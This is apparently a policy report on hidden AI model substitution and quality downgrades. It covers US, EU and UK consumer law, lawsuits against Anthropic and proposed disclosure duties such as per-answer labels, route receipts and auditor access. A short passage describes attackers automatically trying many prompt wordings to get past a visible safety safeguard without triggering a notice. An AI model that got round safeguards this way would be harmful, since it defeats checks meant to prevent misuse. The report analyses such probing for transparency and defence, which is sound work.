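Suppose a provider's terms contain the sentence "We may change or discontinue any part of the service at any time." Read literally, the second item in the Connecticut notice covers only whether the provider has discretion to reduce quality, and this sentence implies that the provider does. But the sentence doesn't mention quality, and a customer could think it refers to new features or a redesigned app. The attorney general could argue that the sentence doesn't give a reasonable consumer enough information to decide.

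A provider could probably meet that objection with a plainer sentence, such as "We may reduce the quality of any feature, including by using a less capable model." It would also have to put the sentence in a notice that the customer accepts in writing. Subscription Insider's *Connecticut Requires Written Acceptance for Certain AI Subscription Renewals* (2026) points out that the law doesn't prescribe any screen, button or wording for this. So a provider might put the sentence in a long document and ask the customer to tick a box.

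General wording is less likely to satisfy the first item, which requires disclosure of the limits themselves. If a provider always moves subscribers to a smaller model after a set number of messages, that is arguably a limit on quality that the provider knows about and can describe. A sentence reserving the right to make changes would not disclose that limit to the customer.

Even the plainer sentence would do little to help a subscriber whose model the provider later replaced. The provider doesn't have to explain when or why it uses its discretion, or which model it will substitute. If that discretion hasn't changed, the renewal notice doesn't have to mention it again.

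The law may still produce useful evidence. According to PYMNTS's *Connecticut Makes AI's Fine Print a Consumer Protection Issue*, companies will probably need better records of what customers accepted and when, which could matter in a billing dispute. No enforcement action under the law appears to have been published in its first two months. The attorney general's September summary of new laws, *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026), covers chatbots for children and AI in employment but doesn't mention AI subscriptions.

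### Deception under US federal law

Section 5 of the FTC Act, the law that the FTC used against AT&T's "unlimited" plans, bans deceptive practices in almost every industry. Under a policy the FTC set out in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The consumers are interpreting it reasonably in the circumstances.
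3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

Suppose a subscriber selects Claude Opus 5.5 from an app's menu and a cheaper model answers without any notice. The provider has made a false claim about which model will answer. It is reasonable for the subscriber to believe the menu, because its purpose is to let users choose a model and the subscriber can't see which one the server runs. The claim is also material, because people pay more to use stronger models and the FTC presumes that express claims matter to buyers. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the provider intended to deceive anyone.

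The case is weaker when the provider promised less or disclosed more. No court appears to have applied the test to model routing, so the assessments in this table are predictions.

| What the user chose | What happened | Strength of a deception claim |
|---|---|---|
| A named model | A different model answered, with no notice | Strong |
| A named model | A different model answered, and the app labeled the answer with its name | Weak, unless the provider had promised not to switch |
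| "Auto" | A cheap model answered | Weak, unless the provider had promised a minimum model |
| A named model | A 4-bit copy of it answered | Depends on whether customers reasonably expect full precision and would notice the difference |
| A named model | The right model answered with less reasoning than before | Depends on what the provider had said about reasoning or performance |

A sentence in the terms of service would not necessarily protect the provider in the first row, because the FTC has long held that fine print rarely corrects a misleading headline claim. A menu that shows one model's name on every request is more prominent than a clause the customer saw once.

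The FTC can also order a company to hand over documents that customers can't get, including routing logs. AI providers are not common carriers, so they are unlikely to delay a case for years by disputing the agency's authority, as AT&T did.

The FTC's power to punish is more limited. It generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ended the FTC's usual way of getting refunds directly from a court, which left the agency with slower procedures. Customers can't sue under Section 5, so private lawsuits rely on state law or the contract.

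### The FTC's 2026 proposal

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that would apply the deception test to a model's design as well as its advertising. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) explains that the statement carries out an executive order from President Trump against state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". Colorado's AI law is the main example.

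The FTC reasons that AI companies have spent years marketing their products as tools that try to give the best answer. In its view, a company that secretly steers answers toward another goal misleads its customers, even if it does so to comply with a state law. The goal can be ideological or not, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy and Output*. According to Spencer Fane (2026), wrong answers caused by technical limits would not by themselves count as deception, nor would blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks.

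A company could avoid the problem by disclosing its aims. But PYMNTS's *FTC Puts AI Developers at Center of Regulatory Crossfire* reports that the disclosure would have to be clear, conspicuous and persistent, and that terms of service or fine print would probably not be enough. This is stricter than Connecticut's law, which a single notice can satisfy. The FTC justifies the standard partly by citing research that users accept AI answers without further checking more than 90% of the time.

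Anthropic originally planned to secretly weaken some of Claude Fable 5's answers, which fits the FTC's theory fairly well. The restricted work was AI research, most of it legal, so it would have been harder for Anthropic to argue that it was preventing dangerous uses.

Routing to save money fits less well. Cutting costs is an undisclosed aim that can make answers worse, but Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) describes the marketing promise as the best answer possible "within technical and resource constraints". A provider could argue that a crowded server or a limited budget is such a constraint. A provider that displayed the wrong model's name could not rely on this argument, because the ordinary deception test already covers false labels.

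The proposal would be guidance rather than a binding rule, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

Critics want the FTC to drop its AI policy proposal. In a joint comment, EFF (2026) argued that the proposal violates the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. EFF also argued that the FTC lacks the power to override state AI laws that Congress has left in place, and that vague wording would let officials informally pressure developers. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) urged the agency to return to its core work of protecting consumers. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) objected that the proposal doesn't identify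 a single deceived consumer, and cited Supreme Court decisions that protect video games and other new media as speech.

These objections are serious when applied to rules about what a chatbot says on a disputed subject, but much weaker against a rule on model names. Which model answered is a fact about a product, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims. The FTC also argues that federal law overrides state laws that conflict with its policy, but Connecticut's subscription rule should survive that argument because it requires a notice about the service and doesn't require changing any answer.

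### Two lawsuits against Anthropic

Customers have sued AI providers over the amount and quality of service they received, but no lawsuit appears to accuse a provider of secretly answering with a different model.

In *Kahn v. Anthropic* (2026), filed in federal court in San Francisco on 14 June, a subscriber alleges that Anthropic exaggerated the usage included in its most expensive individual plans. Anthropic advertised "Max 5x" and "Max 20x" as offering five and twenty times more usage than its Pro plan. Karl Kahn, who moved up to Max 20x in April 2026, relies mainly on emails that Anthropic allegedly sent to subscribers in July 2025. Each group received figures only for its own plan, so no subscriber could compare them from a single email. The complaint puts them side by side:

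| Plan | Price per month | Sonnet 4 hours per week | Multiple of Pro | Opus 4 hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $17 to $20 | 40–80 | 1 | Not given |
| Max 5x | $100 | 140–280 | 3.5 | 15–35 |
| Max 20x | $200 | 240–480 | 6 | 24–40 |

Anthropic also advertised a 50% saving on Max 20x. On these figures, an hour of Sonnet 4 would have cost about 17% more on Max 20x than on Max 5x, because Max 20x was twice the price but provided only 71% more hours.

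The evidence has weaknesses. The emails were about nine months old when Kahn bought Max 20x, so they may not describe the allowance he received. They also gave rough ranges for "most" users. The complaint estimates that Max 20x delivers up to eight times Pro's usage of Opus, but this assumes that Pro gets exactly one-fifth of the Max 5x allowance, a ratio the complaint disputes for Sonnet.

Anthropic might also argue that the multiples describe usage within each five-hour session rather than over a week. One customer quoted in the complaint noticed that Max 20x seemed to lengthen the sessions more than it raised the weekly limit. Kahn argues that a reasonable buyer would expect the multiple to apply to the week or month, and that nothing on the sales pages explained otherwise. The only caveats on those pages were that usage limits applied and that plans could change "at Anthropic's discretion".

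Kahn seeks damages, refunds and a court order on behalf of other subscribers. Anthropic declined to comment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max*. As of that June report, no court had ruled on the allegations or allowed the case to proceed as a class action.

The second case, *Pascual v. Anthropic*, is closer to a complaint about hidden downgrades. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026) reports that Isabelo Pascual sued in the same federal district on behalf of people who subscribed directly between 4 March and 6 May 2026. He alleges that Anthropic delivered less than they had paid for. From 26 March, five-hour allowances ran out faster during busy weekday hours. He also cites that spring's faults in Claude Code.

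Anthropic acknowledged most of the Claude Code problems in its April postmortem, so Pascual may not need to prove they happened. He would probably still have to show that Anthropic promised something better or that keeping the full fee was unlawful. Anthropic reset customers' limits, then raised them on 6 May and ended the peak-hour rule. It could present these steps as compensation, but Pascual objects that nobody received a refund for the earlier weeks. As of early August, the case was still a proposed class action.

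Both cases depend heavily on Anthropic's own statements. A customer suing over substitution would need similar evidence, such as the server log that exposed the Codex switch. Without it, the customer would have to persuade a court with a statistical test, and the provider could attribute any difference the test found to its settings.

### Changing a digital service in the EU

European consumers have a stronger position when a provider changes a service they are paying for. Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive, adopted in 2019, covers digital services supplied over time. A provider may make changes beyond those needed to keep the service as promised only if:

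- the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it;
- the consumer pays nothing extra;
- the provider informs the consumer clearly.

If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the provider must also give reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer then has at least 30 days to end the contract free of charge. This right doesn't apply if the provider lets the consumer keep the unchanged version at no extra cost and that version still works as promised.

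A clause that lets the provider make changes at its own discretion gives no reason for them, so it would probably fail the first condition. A provider could easily write a better clause. The directive's preamble accepts a growing number of users as a possible reason, which might cover moving people to a smaller model when servers are full. The provider would still have to tell those users about the change.

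The article suits lasting changes, such as retiring a model, better than switches between messages. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, a European subscriber could have argued that the change required advance notice and a right to cancel. But the preamble calls for an objective assessment of the harm, so a subscriber's attachment to a particular model might carry little weight if its replacement performed better.

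If a provider secretly switched models on individual requests, the consumer would more likely argue that the service didn't match its description. Under the directive, the consumer has to bring some evidence of a fault, but the provider then has to prove that what it supplied during the subscription matched the contract. A provider that kept no record of which model answered could find this difficult. If it couldn't prove this, the consumer could demand a correction, then a lower price for the affected period or, if the fault was serious enough, an end to the contract.

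The directive protects only consumers, so a company that buys API access has to rely on its contract. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans misleading omissions and false claims about a product's main characteristics, also protects only consumers. A false model name in a menu could violate that directive for much the same reasons it could violate Section 5.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but not which one. Companies that make general-purpose models must also give technical documentation to businesses that build on those models. The documentation describes the named model, but a developer can't use it to check whether that model answered a particular request.

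The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission has been preparing on manipulative design, subscriptions and other online practices, imposes no duties on AI providers yet. The Commission had scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026, and Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text.

### The UK's 2024 act

The UK has similar rules against misleading consumers but a quicker way to enforce them. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has allowed the Competition and Markets Authority to find that a company broke these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. The act covers false statements and the omission of information that an average consumer needs to make a decision, so the regulator could pursue an undisclosed switch of models even if the provider never gave a false model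 name.

An older law, the Consumer Rights Act 2015, allows a trader to modify digital content if the contract permits it, but the modified version must still match its description. To the extent this applies to a chatbot, a provider could update a model sold under a general name more freely than one sold as a fixed version.

### What the companies reserve

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differ in where and in how much detail they describe their freedom to change models. OpenAI's help page comes closest to reserving a right to substitute models, as it warns that ChatGPT may use another, unnamed model after a user reaches a Thinking limit. Anthropic's sales pages reserve a right to change prices and plans in general, and Google's promise to give developers advance notice applies to its "latest" model names.

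OpenAI's sentence would be useful in a Connecticut notice because it describes the change subscribers are likely to experience. On a help page, only people who look for it will see it, and nobody has to accept it before paying. Anthropic's broad wording leaves more room to change a plan but includes less about quality, so it would be weaker evidence that a subscriber had agreed to a lesser model. None of these statements would make it lawful to show a customer the name of a model that didn't produce the answer.

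## Which disclosure duties would work for AI?

Consumer law already forbids a provider from naming the wrong model, but it gives customers few ways to find out when this happens. A new disclosure duty could help if lawmakers can answer four questions about it:

1. What event triggers the duty?
2. What baseline does the provider compare the service with?
3. Who can check that the provider complied?
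4. What does the duty cost an honest provider?

Existing rules often leave the first two open. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note that AI governance rules refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining them, so providers largely decide what to report. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes a similar problem in laws on training data, which require disclosures too general to achieve the laws' aims.

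### How AI compares with slow connections and small packages

Some features of an AI service can be measured in standard units, as connection speed can, and anyone can time a response or count failed requests. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) proposes a duty based on such measurements, which would bar a dominant provider from giving its own apps materially faster or more reliable service than it gives rival companies that buy access to its models. In the paper's example, an auditor would flag a gap of more than 15% in the slowest response times or the rate of rejected requests if it lasted seven days without a documented reason.

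Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI* describes model legislation with a similar aim, which would ban unreasonable discrimination between similar customers in access, speed, cost or quality. The report's case study is Windsurf, a programming tool that lost access to Claude after news reports that OpenAI might buy it. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* argues for the same principle and compares AI companies with internet providers that throttled rival services. All three proposals target favoritism, so a provider that secretly sent every customer's requests to a cheaper model could still comply.

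A model's version is more like the weight printed on a package, because it is a definite fact that the seller knows and can state. But AI customers have no tool for checking the version the way a shopper can weigh a chocolate bar at home.

Quality is harder to regulate than speed or weight because it has no agreed unit and the harm from a substitution depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that a small model can nearly match a larger one on science questions but fall well behind it in mathematics. Lawmakers can therefore more easily regulate claims about which model answered than claims about how good the answer was. The table applies the four questions to seven possible duties.

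| Duty | Trigger | Baseline | Who can check | Cost to an honest provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label naming the exact served version | Every answer | The version the user chose | Customers can read it, but proving it true takes records or signed receipts | Low |
| Advance notice before a name moves | A planned change of version behind a name | The version now behind that name | Anyone with a dated public list of names and versions | Running the old version during the notice period |
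| Statement at sale for "auto" products | A sale, a renewal or a change to the list | The listed models and conditions | Customers, by comparing labels with the list | Low |
| Setting that stops a request instead of switching | Any switch away from the chosen model | The user's choice | Customers, if labels are honest | More errors and support requests |
| Published rerouting shares, by reason | A fixed reporting date | All requests in the period | An auditor who can see the logs | Low if the router records reasons |
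| Auditor access | A schedule or a complaint | A fixed reference version | The auditor | Keeping old versions available and answering false alarms |
| Guaranteed minimum quality | A score below the minimum | An agreed test | Anyone who can run enough questions | High and hard to predict |

### A label on every answer

*Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) proposes a "route receipt", a short record with each answer that shows whether a fallback occurred, whether a safety system intervened, and which details the provider withheld. The fields for the requested and served models are optional in the draft, so a disclosure rule would have to make them mandatory.

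Providers already have much of this information. OpenTelemetry, a standard for monitoring software, defines separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded. Anthropic's API returns the name of the model that responded. When a refusal causes a fallback to another model, the API also returns the category of the refusal.

A label on every answer naming the model that produced it covers cases that a notice at the moment of switching misses. For example, when Anthropic's API sends later requests in a conversation straight to the fallback model, the answers carry that model's name but no marker of a switch, because no model refused those requests.

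The label also has to reach the person reading the answer. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. None of the seven that also ran chatbots disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using. App makers that build on another company's model would need to pass that model's label on to their own users.

A model's behavior can vary widely even when the provider names it correctly. *The name is not the model* describes a test that sent the same 100 harmful requests to one Gemini alias through two routes. The model complied with 57% of them on one route and 12% on the other. A useful label would therefore also record deliberate changes to how the model answers, such as lower reasoning effort or a safety modification. Hosts could add the numerical precision at which they run the model. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall checked,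 only Together AI disclosed this for individual models.

Critics can reasonably object that users ignore notices. For example, most Claude Code users kept the lower default effort. If every answer has a label, people may stop noticing it, while the provider gains the legal defense that it disclosed the switch.

But a label can work even if very few people read it. One Codex subscriber's log was enough to bring that switch to public attention, and a developer's program can check every label automatically. Disclosure can also affect which model people choose. In an experiment with 365 people, *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) found that disclosing energy use raised the share who chose a smaller model from 4.7% to 39.3%. The effect depended partly on people's environmental attitudes, so it might differ for information about quality. The experiment is still a good reason to put important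 facts in the model menu as well as beside the answer.

A more serious objection is that visible safeguards are easier to probe. Anthropic gave this reason for hiding Fable 5's safeguard on AI research, in the statement that Willison reproduced. An attacker can automatically try hundreds of wordings and keep those that produce no notice.

Yet Anthropic made Fable's biology and cybersecurity safeguards visible from the first day, although the misuse they guard against is at least as dangerous as the kind the AI research safeguard addresses. Hiding the AI research safeguard would also have worked worst against its main targets, companies that build AI models, because they know how to test the quality of an answer. An ordinary researcher who was wrongly flagged might never suspect anything.

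Providers have other ways to discourage probing. Anthropic charges for some refused requests, and OpenAI can reroute all of a Codex user's requests after repeated flags, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026).

Schmalbach's receipt would let a provider withhold sensitive details if it marked them as redacted and said why. Redaction would hide why a provider intervened better than it would hide that it intervened. If the provider redacted the safety field only when it intervened, an attacker would learn as much from the redaction as from a notice, but if it redacted the field on every answer, honest users would learn nothing from it. A rule could reasonably let providers keep their thresholds secret but require them to disclose each intervention.

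### Notice before a name moves

When a provider points an alias at a different model version, it knows the date and both versions in advance. Yet only two of the nine companies Abraham and Bucknall examined published a central list of which version each alias currently stood for. DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A public list with dates would take little effort to publish and would let a developer match a change in test results to a change of model.

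DeepSeek dropped its planned redirection for V4 Pro after customers had heard of it but before it took effect, which shows how advance notice can help.

It is harder to decide which smaller changes need a notice. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers:

- A capability trigger applies when test scores or refusals shift beyond a set threshold, or a dangerous new ability appears. The provider would have to evaluate the model again.
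- A drift trigger applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift beyond a threshold. The provider would have to update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the provider changes a part of the system, such as the system prompt, a safety classifier, the routing policy or the computing budget. The provider would have to disclose the change within a set period.

The component trigger is the easiest to apply because the provider knows when it has edited a system prompt or lowered a reasoning limit, and nobody has to agree on a measure of quality first. This trigger would have covered all three changes behind the Claude Code complaints in spring 2026, including the one that introduced a bug Anthropic didn't know about. The main drawback is that a large provider may change something every day, and customers could struggle to find the important entries in a long log.

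The other two triggers depend on thresholds, which Abraham and Bucknall offer only as illustrations. A provider could tune its model to the fixed prompts while its other answers changed. It could also make a series of small changes that each stayed below the threshold. To catch gradual changes, providers could compare each update with the version they originally released as well as the one it replaced. Hungary's shrinkflation rule similarly compares packages with those from a fixed earlier period.

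### What an "auto" product may use

A customer who buys an "auto" product has agreed to let the provider choose the model, but may not know which models it chooses from. Before the sale, the provider could list those models and the main conditions for using each, such as "a smaller model answers after 100 messages in five hours". This would give customers far more information than the Connecticut notice, which need only say that the provider may reduce quality.

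Providers may object that their routing rules are trade secrets. GMagazine reports that the programming tool Cursor trained its router on more than 600,000 live requests and published its routing rules without naming the model it uses for each type of task. The objection is stronger against a rule that every answer be labeled with the model that produced it, because a competitor could send the router thousands of prompts, record which model answered each one, and train a copy.

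But the competitor would have to pay for those answers and would probably gain little, because the leading routers perform almost equally well. Schmalbach notes that Amazon's Bedrock service already returns the name of the model its router selected. The provider can disclose which models it uses and keep its scoring formula secret.

Besanson and Celani would go further for dominant companies whose models choose between software tools or outside services. These companies would keep auditable records of which options were eligible, which one the model selected, and whether a commercial relationship influenced the choice. The records would help an auditor spot a router that favors its owner's products, which a list of eligible models can't reveal.

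### Stopping instead of switching

Some users would rather wait than get an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic's apps already have a setting that pauses a flagged conversation, and OpenAI's API returns an error when a cybersecurity check blocks a request. A general duty would also give users that choice when providers switch models for other reasons, including overloaded servers.

Providers can most reasonably object here that they have to manage capacity minute by minute. Demand can jump without warning, so they can't give two weeks' notice of a spike, and an outage may hurt users more than a slightly worse answer. If the law made switching difficult, providers would have to keep more spare chips or turn more people away.

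The last point rules out advance notice of individual switches, but a provider can still label an answer as it sends it. OpenAI does this for customers who pay extra for priority processing, according to Schmalbach. If their traffic grows too fast, OpenAI may move some requests to standard processing. It then charges the standard rate and reports the change in the response. Anthropic's API returns an error when the requested model is overloaded. Companies can also inform the public quickly. GitHub posted two updates within 12 minutes during a failure of GPT-5.3-Codex in July 2026 (GitHub, *Disruption with GPT 5.3 Codex*, 2026).

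Most people never change the default, so it matters whether a service switches models or returns an error by default. In a chat app, switching with a visible label is probably better, since the user can read the label and try again. An API should return an error unless the developer has approved a second model, because the developer may have tested only the first.

### Published shares of rerouted traffic

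A customer learns from a label only about one answer, while a quarterly report could show how often the provider switches models and why. Schmalbach's suggested reasons for a fallback include rate limits, capacity, provider errors, refusals and policy. Publishing totals for each reason would give attackers almost no help in getting around a filter.

The overall share of rerouted requests can make a serious problem look trivial. Fable 5's hidden safeguard would have affected a tiny share of all traffic, but possibly a large share of a few organizations' requests. Providers should also report how many customers had more than, say, 5% of their requests rerouted.

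Customers could pool their labels to roughly check the published figures, but a provider that falsified its labels could falsify the totals to match, so an auditor would need to sample the routing logs and compare them with server records. A count of rerouted requests would also miss answers that the provider weakened without changing the model, unless the rule defines those as rerouted.

### Access for auditors

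Auditors first need permission to test. Six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study had terms that restricted benchmarking or could plausibly discourage it. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score for transparency, banned use of its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbor for good-faith tests by auditors and researchers. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim, and notify the provider within a set period. The notice should come after the test, because a provider that knew which requests to expect could treat them better than other requests.

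For the same reason, auditors need accounts that the provider can't distinguish from ordinary ones. They also need a fixed reference version to compare with the live service. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old versions available, so this is technically possible. Keeping old versions available costs more for a large closed model, which occupies expensive chips even when few people use it. A lab could reduce the cost by storing old weights and loading them only for scheduled audits.

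Even if an auditor tests a fixed version of a closed model, the company under investigation still supplies that version. None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model behind the API was the one in its published safety evaluation. To confirm this, the auditor would have to inspect the weights or rely on signed receipts.

An honest provider also risks a false accusation. In one experiment by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, the test flagged 78% of audits in which a different model had answered, but also 8% of audits in which the right model had run at a slightly different temperature. A failed test should therefore lead to an inspection of records before any penalty.

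Records can be especially useful against resellers. If a reseller bills its customers for a billion tokens of a closed model but bought only 900 million, it must explain where the other 100 million came from. Stored answers might account for some of the gap, but an inspector could check whether they do. Comparing these records requires no statistical test, but the authorities must be able to find the seller, and most known shadow APIs have no clearly identified operator.

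Zhang and colleagues advise buyers to verify a seller's legal identity and test the service in at least three separate sessions. They would flag an endpoint whose accuracy had a standard deviation above 5%. They recommend that researchers publish the endpoint, claimed version, access date and price tier, and repeat short identity tests daily or every few thousand requests.

Outside checks seem to have public support. In a 2025 survey of 4,073 US adults, 51% said independent audits would increase their trust in a financial company's use of AI, according to Consumer Reports' *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI*.

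### A guaranteed minimum quality

Consumer Reports also wants regulators to make financial companies publish accuracy figures for AI systems that deal directly with customers. This could work for a bank's chatbot, because the bank knows the right answers to questions about its fees. But no single accuracy figure covers everything a general chatbot does, such as writing poems, planning trips and fixing code.

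Even with an agreed test, proving a small decline takes many questions. Suppose a provider guarantees 80% accuracy and secretly sends 10% of requests to a model that is right 10 percentage points less often. Average accuracy falls to 79%. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, an auditor would need about 10,000 questions to detect the drop. The provider could also train its models on the test. New or private questions would reduce this problem but, as Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge, not eliminate it.

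Price is a more practical basis for compensation. If a seller charged 12 cents for a request to Claude Fable 5.2 but served Claude Haiku 5.5, which would have cost 0.15 cents, it would owe the customer 11.85 cents, whether or not the answer was worse. ACUMEN's petition *Regulate systematic AI model downgrades*, started in April 2026, demands refunds when a provider substantially degrades a paid service. A rule based on price differences would avoid arguments about what counts as substantial, but it would cover only changes of model, so a subscriber whose provider had quietly reduced the model's reasoning would get nothing.

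### Three cases

The table shows whether each duty would have exposed two of the documented cases and a hypothetical reseller that swaps 10% of requests.

| Duty | Codex rerouting | Hidden weakening of Fable 5 | Reseller swapping 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label with the model's name | Yes, if the app displays it | No | No, if the reseller lies |
| Advance notice before a name moves | No | No | No |
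| Statement at sale | Only as a general warning | No, unless it covers weakened answers | No |
| Stop instead of switch | Yes | No, because no switch occurred | No, if the reseller ignores the setting |
| Published shares | Yes, but not who was affected | Only if weakened answers count | No, if the reseller lies |
| Auditor access | Yes, if a test account triggers the check | Only with targeted questions | Often, with enough requests or purchase records |
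| Minimum quality | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only with a very large test |

Disclosure is easiest in the Codex case, because OpenAI's server had already sent the correct model name to the user's computer and the company only had to display it. By April 2026, according to Vaughan, Codex was showing a notice when a request was rerouted. Notice before a model name was reassigned to a different model would not have helped, because OpenAI rerouted particular users and left the name pointing to the same model for everyone else.

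A rule requiring disclosure of only the model's name would not have revealed Fable 5's safeguard, because Fable's own weights could still have produced the weakened answers. A random audit would probably have missed it too, because only about three in 10,000 typical requests would have triggered it. An auditor would have needed to know which topic to test. The component trigger would have required Anthropic to disclose the safeguard, and a label rule covering deliberate changes would have required it to mark each weakened answer.

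A reseller that uses a cheaper model for 10% of answers can still put the expensive model's name on all of them. The label would give the customer a specific false statement to complain about, but someone has to prove it false. Tests that use only the text of the answers may catch a 10% swap if the substitute is very different, but they often miss one from the same model family. For a closed model, the lab could sign each answer before it reached the reseller. The reseller couldn't forge the signature, so the substituted answers would arrive without one.

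### What lawmakers could require now

Large providers already know which model they ran, so they could start labeling answers with it now. The rule should cover the exact version and any deliberate weakening of the model, and it should apply to apps as well as APIs. Providers could also publish a dated list of aliases, give notice before changing one, and tell buyers which models an "auto" product may use. A setting that stops a request instead of switching models is feasible, since Anthropic and OpenAI already offer versions of it. Quarterly figures on switching would take longer for companies whose routers don't yet record the reasons for each switch.

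In the United States, the FTC would be the obvious enforcer. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in September 2026 would give it that role for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

Lawmakers could also protect independent testing now, which would help auditors check resellers and hosts of open models. Rules that require proof for every answer, or that would let outsiders confirm which closed model a lab is serving, should wait until providers can issue signed receipts at reasonable cost. Until then, regulators would have to rely on inspections and penalties for false records.

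Requiring advance notice of every model switch is unworkable as a general rule because demand changes by the minute. So is a legal minimum for the quality of all answers, because no unit exists for measuring it. A business that uses AI for one narrow task can still write a minimum test score into its contract, provided both sides agree on the test questions and on who keeps them secret.
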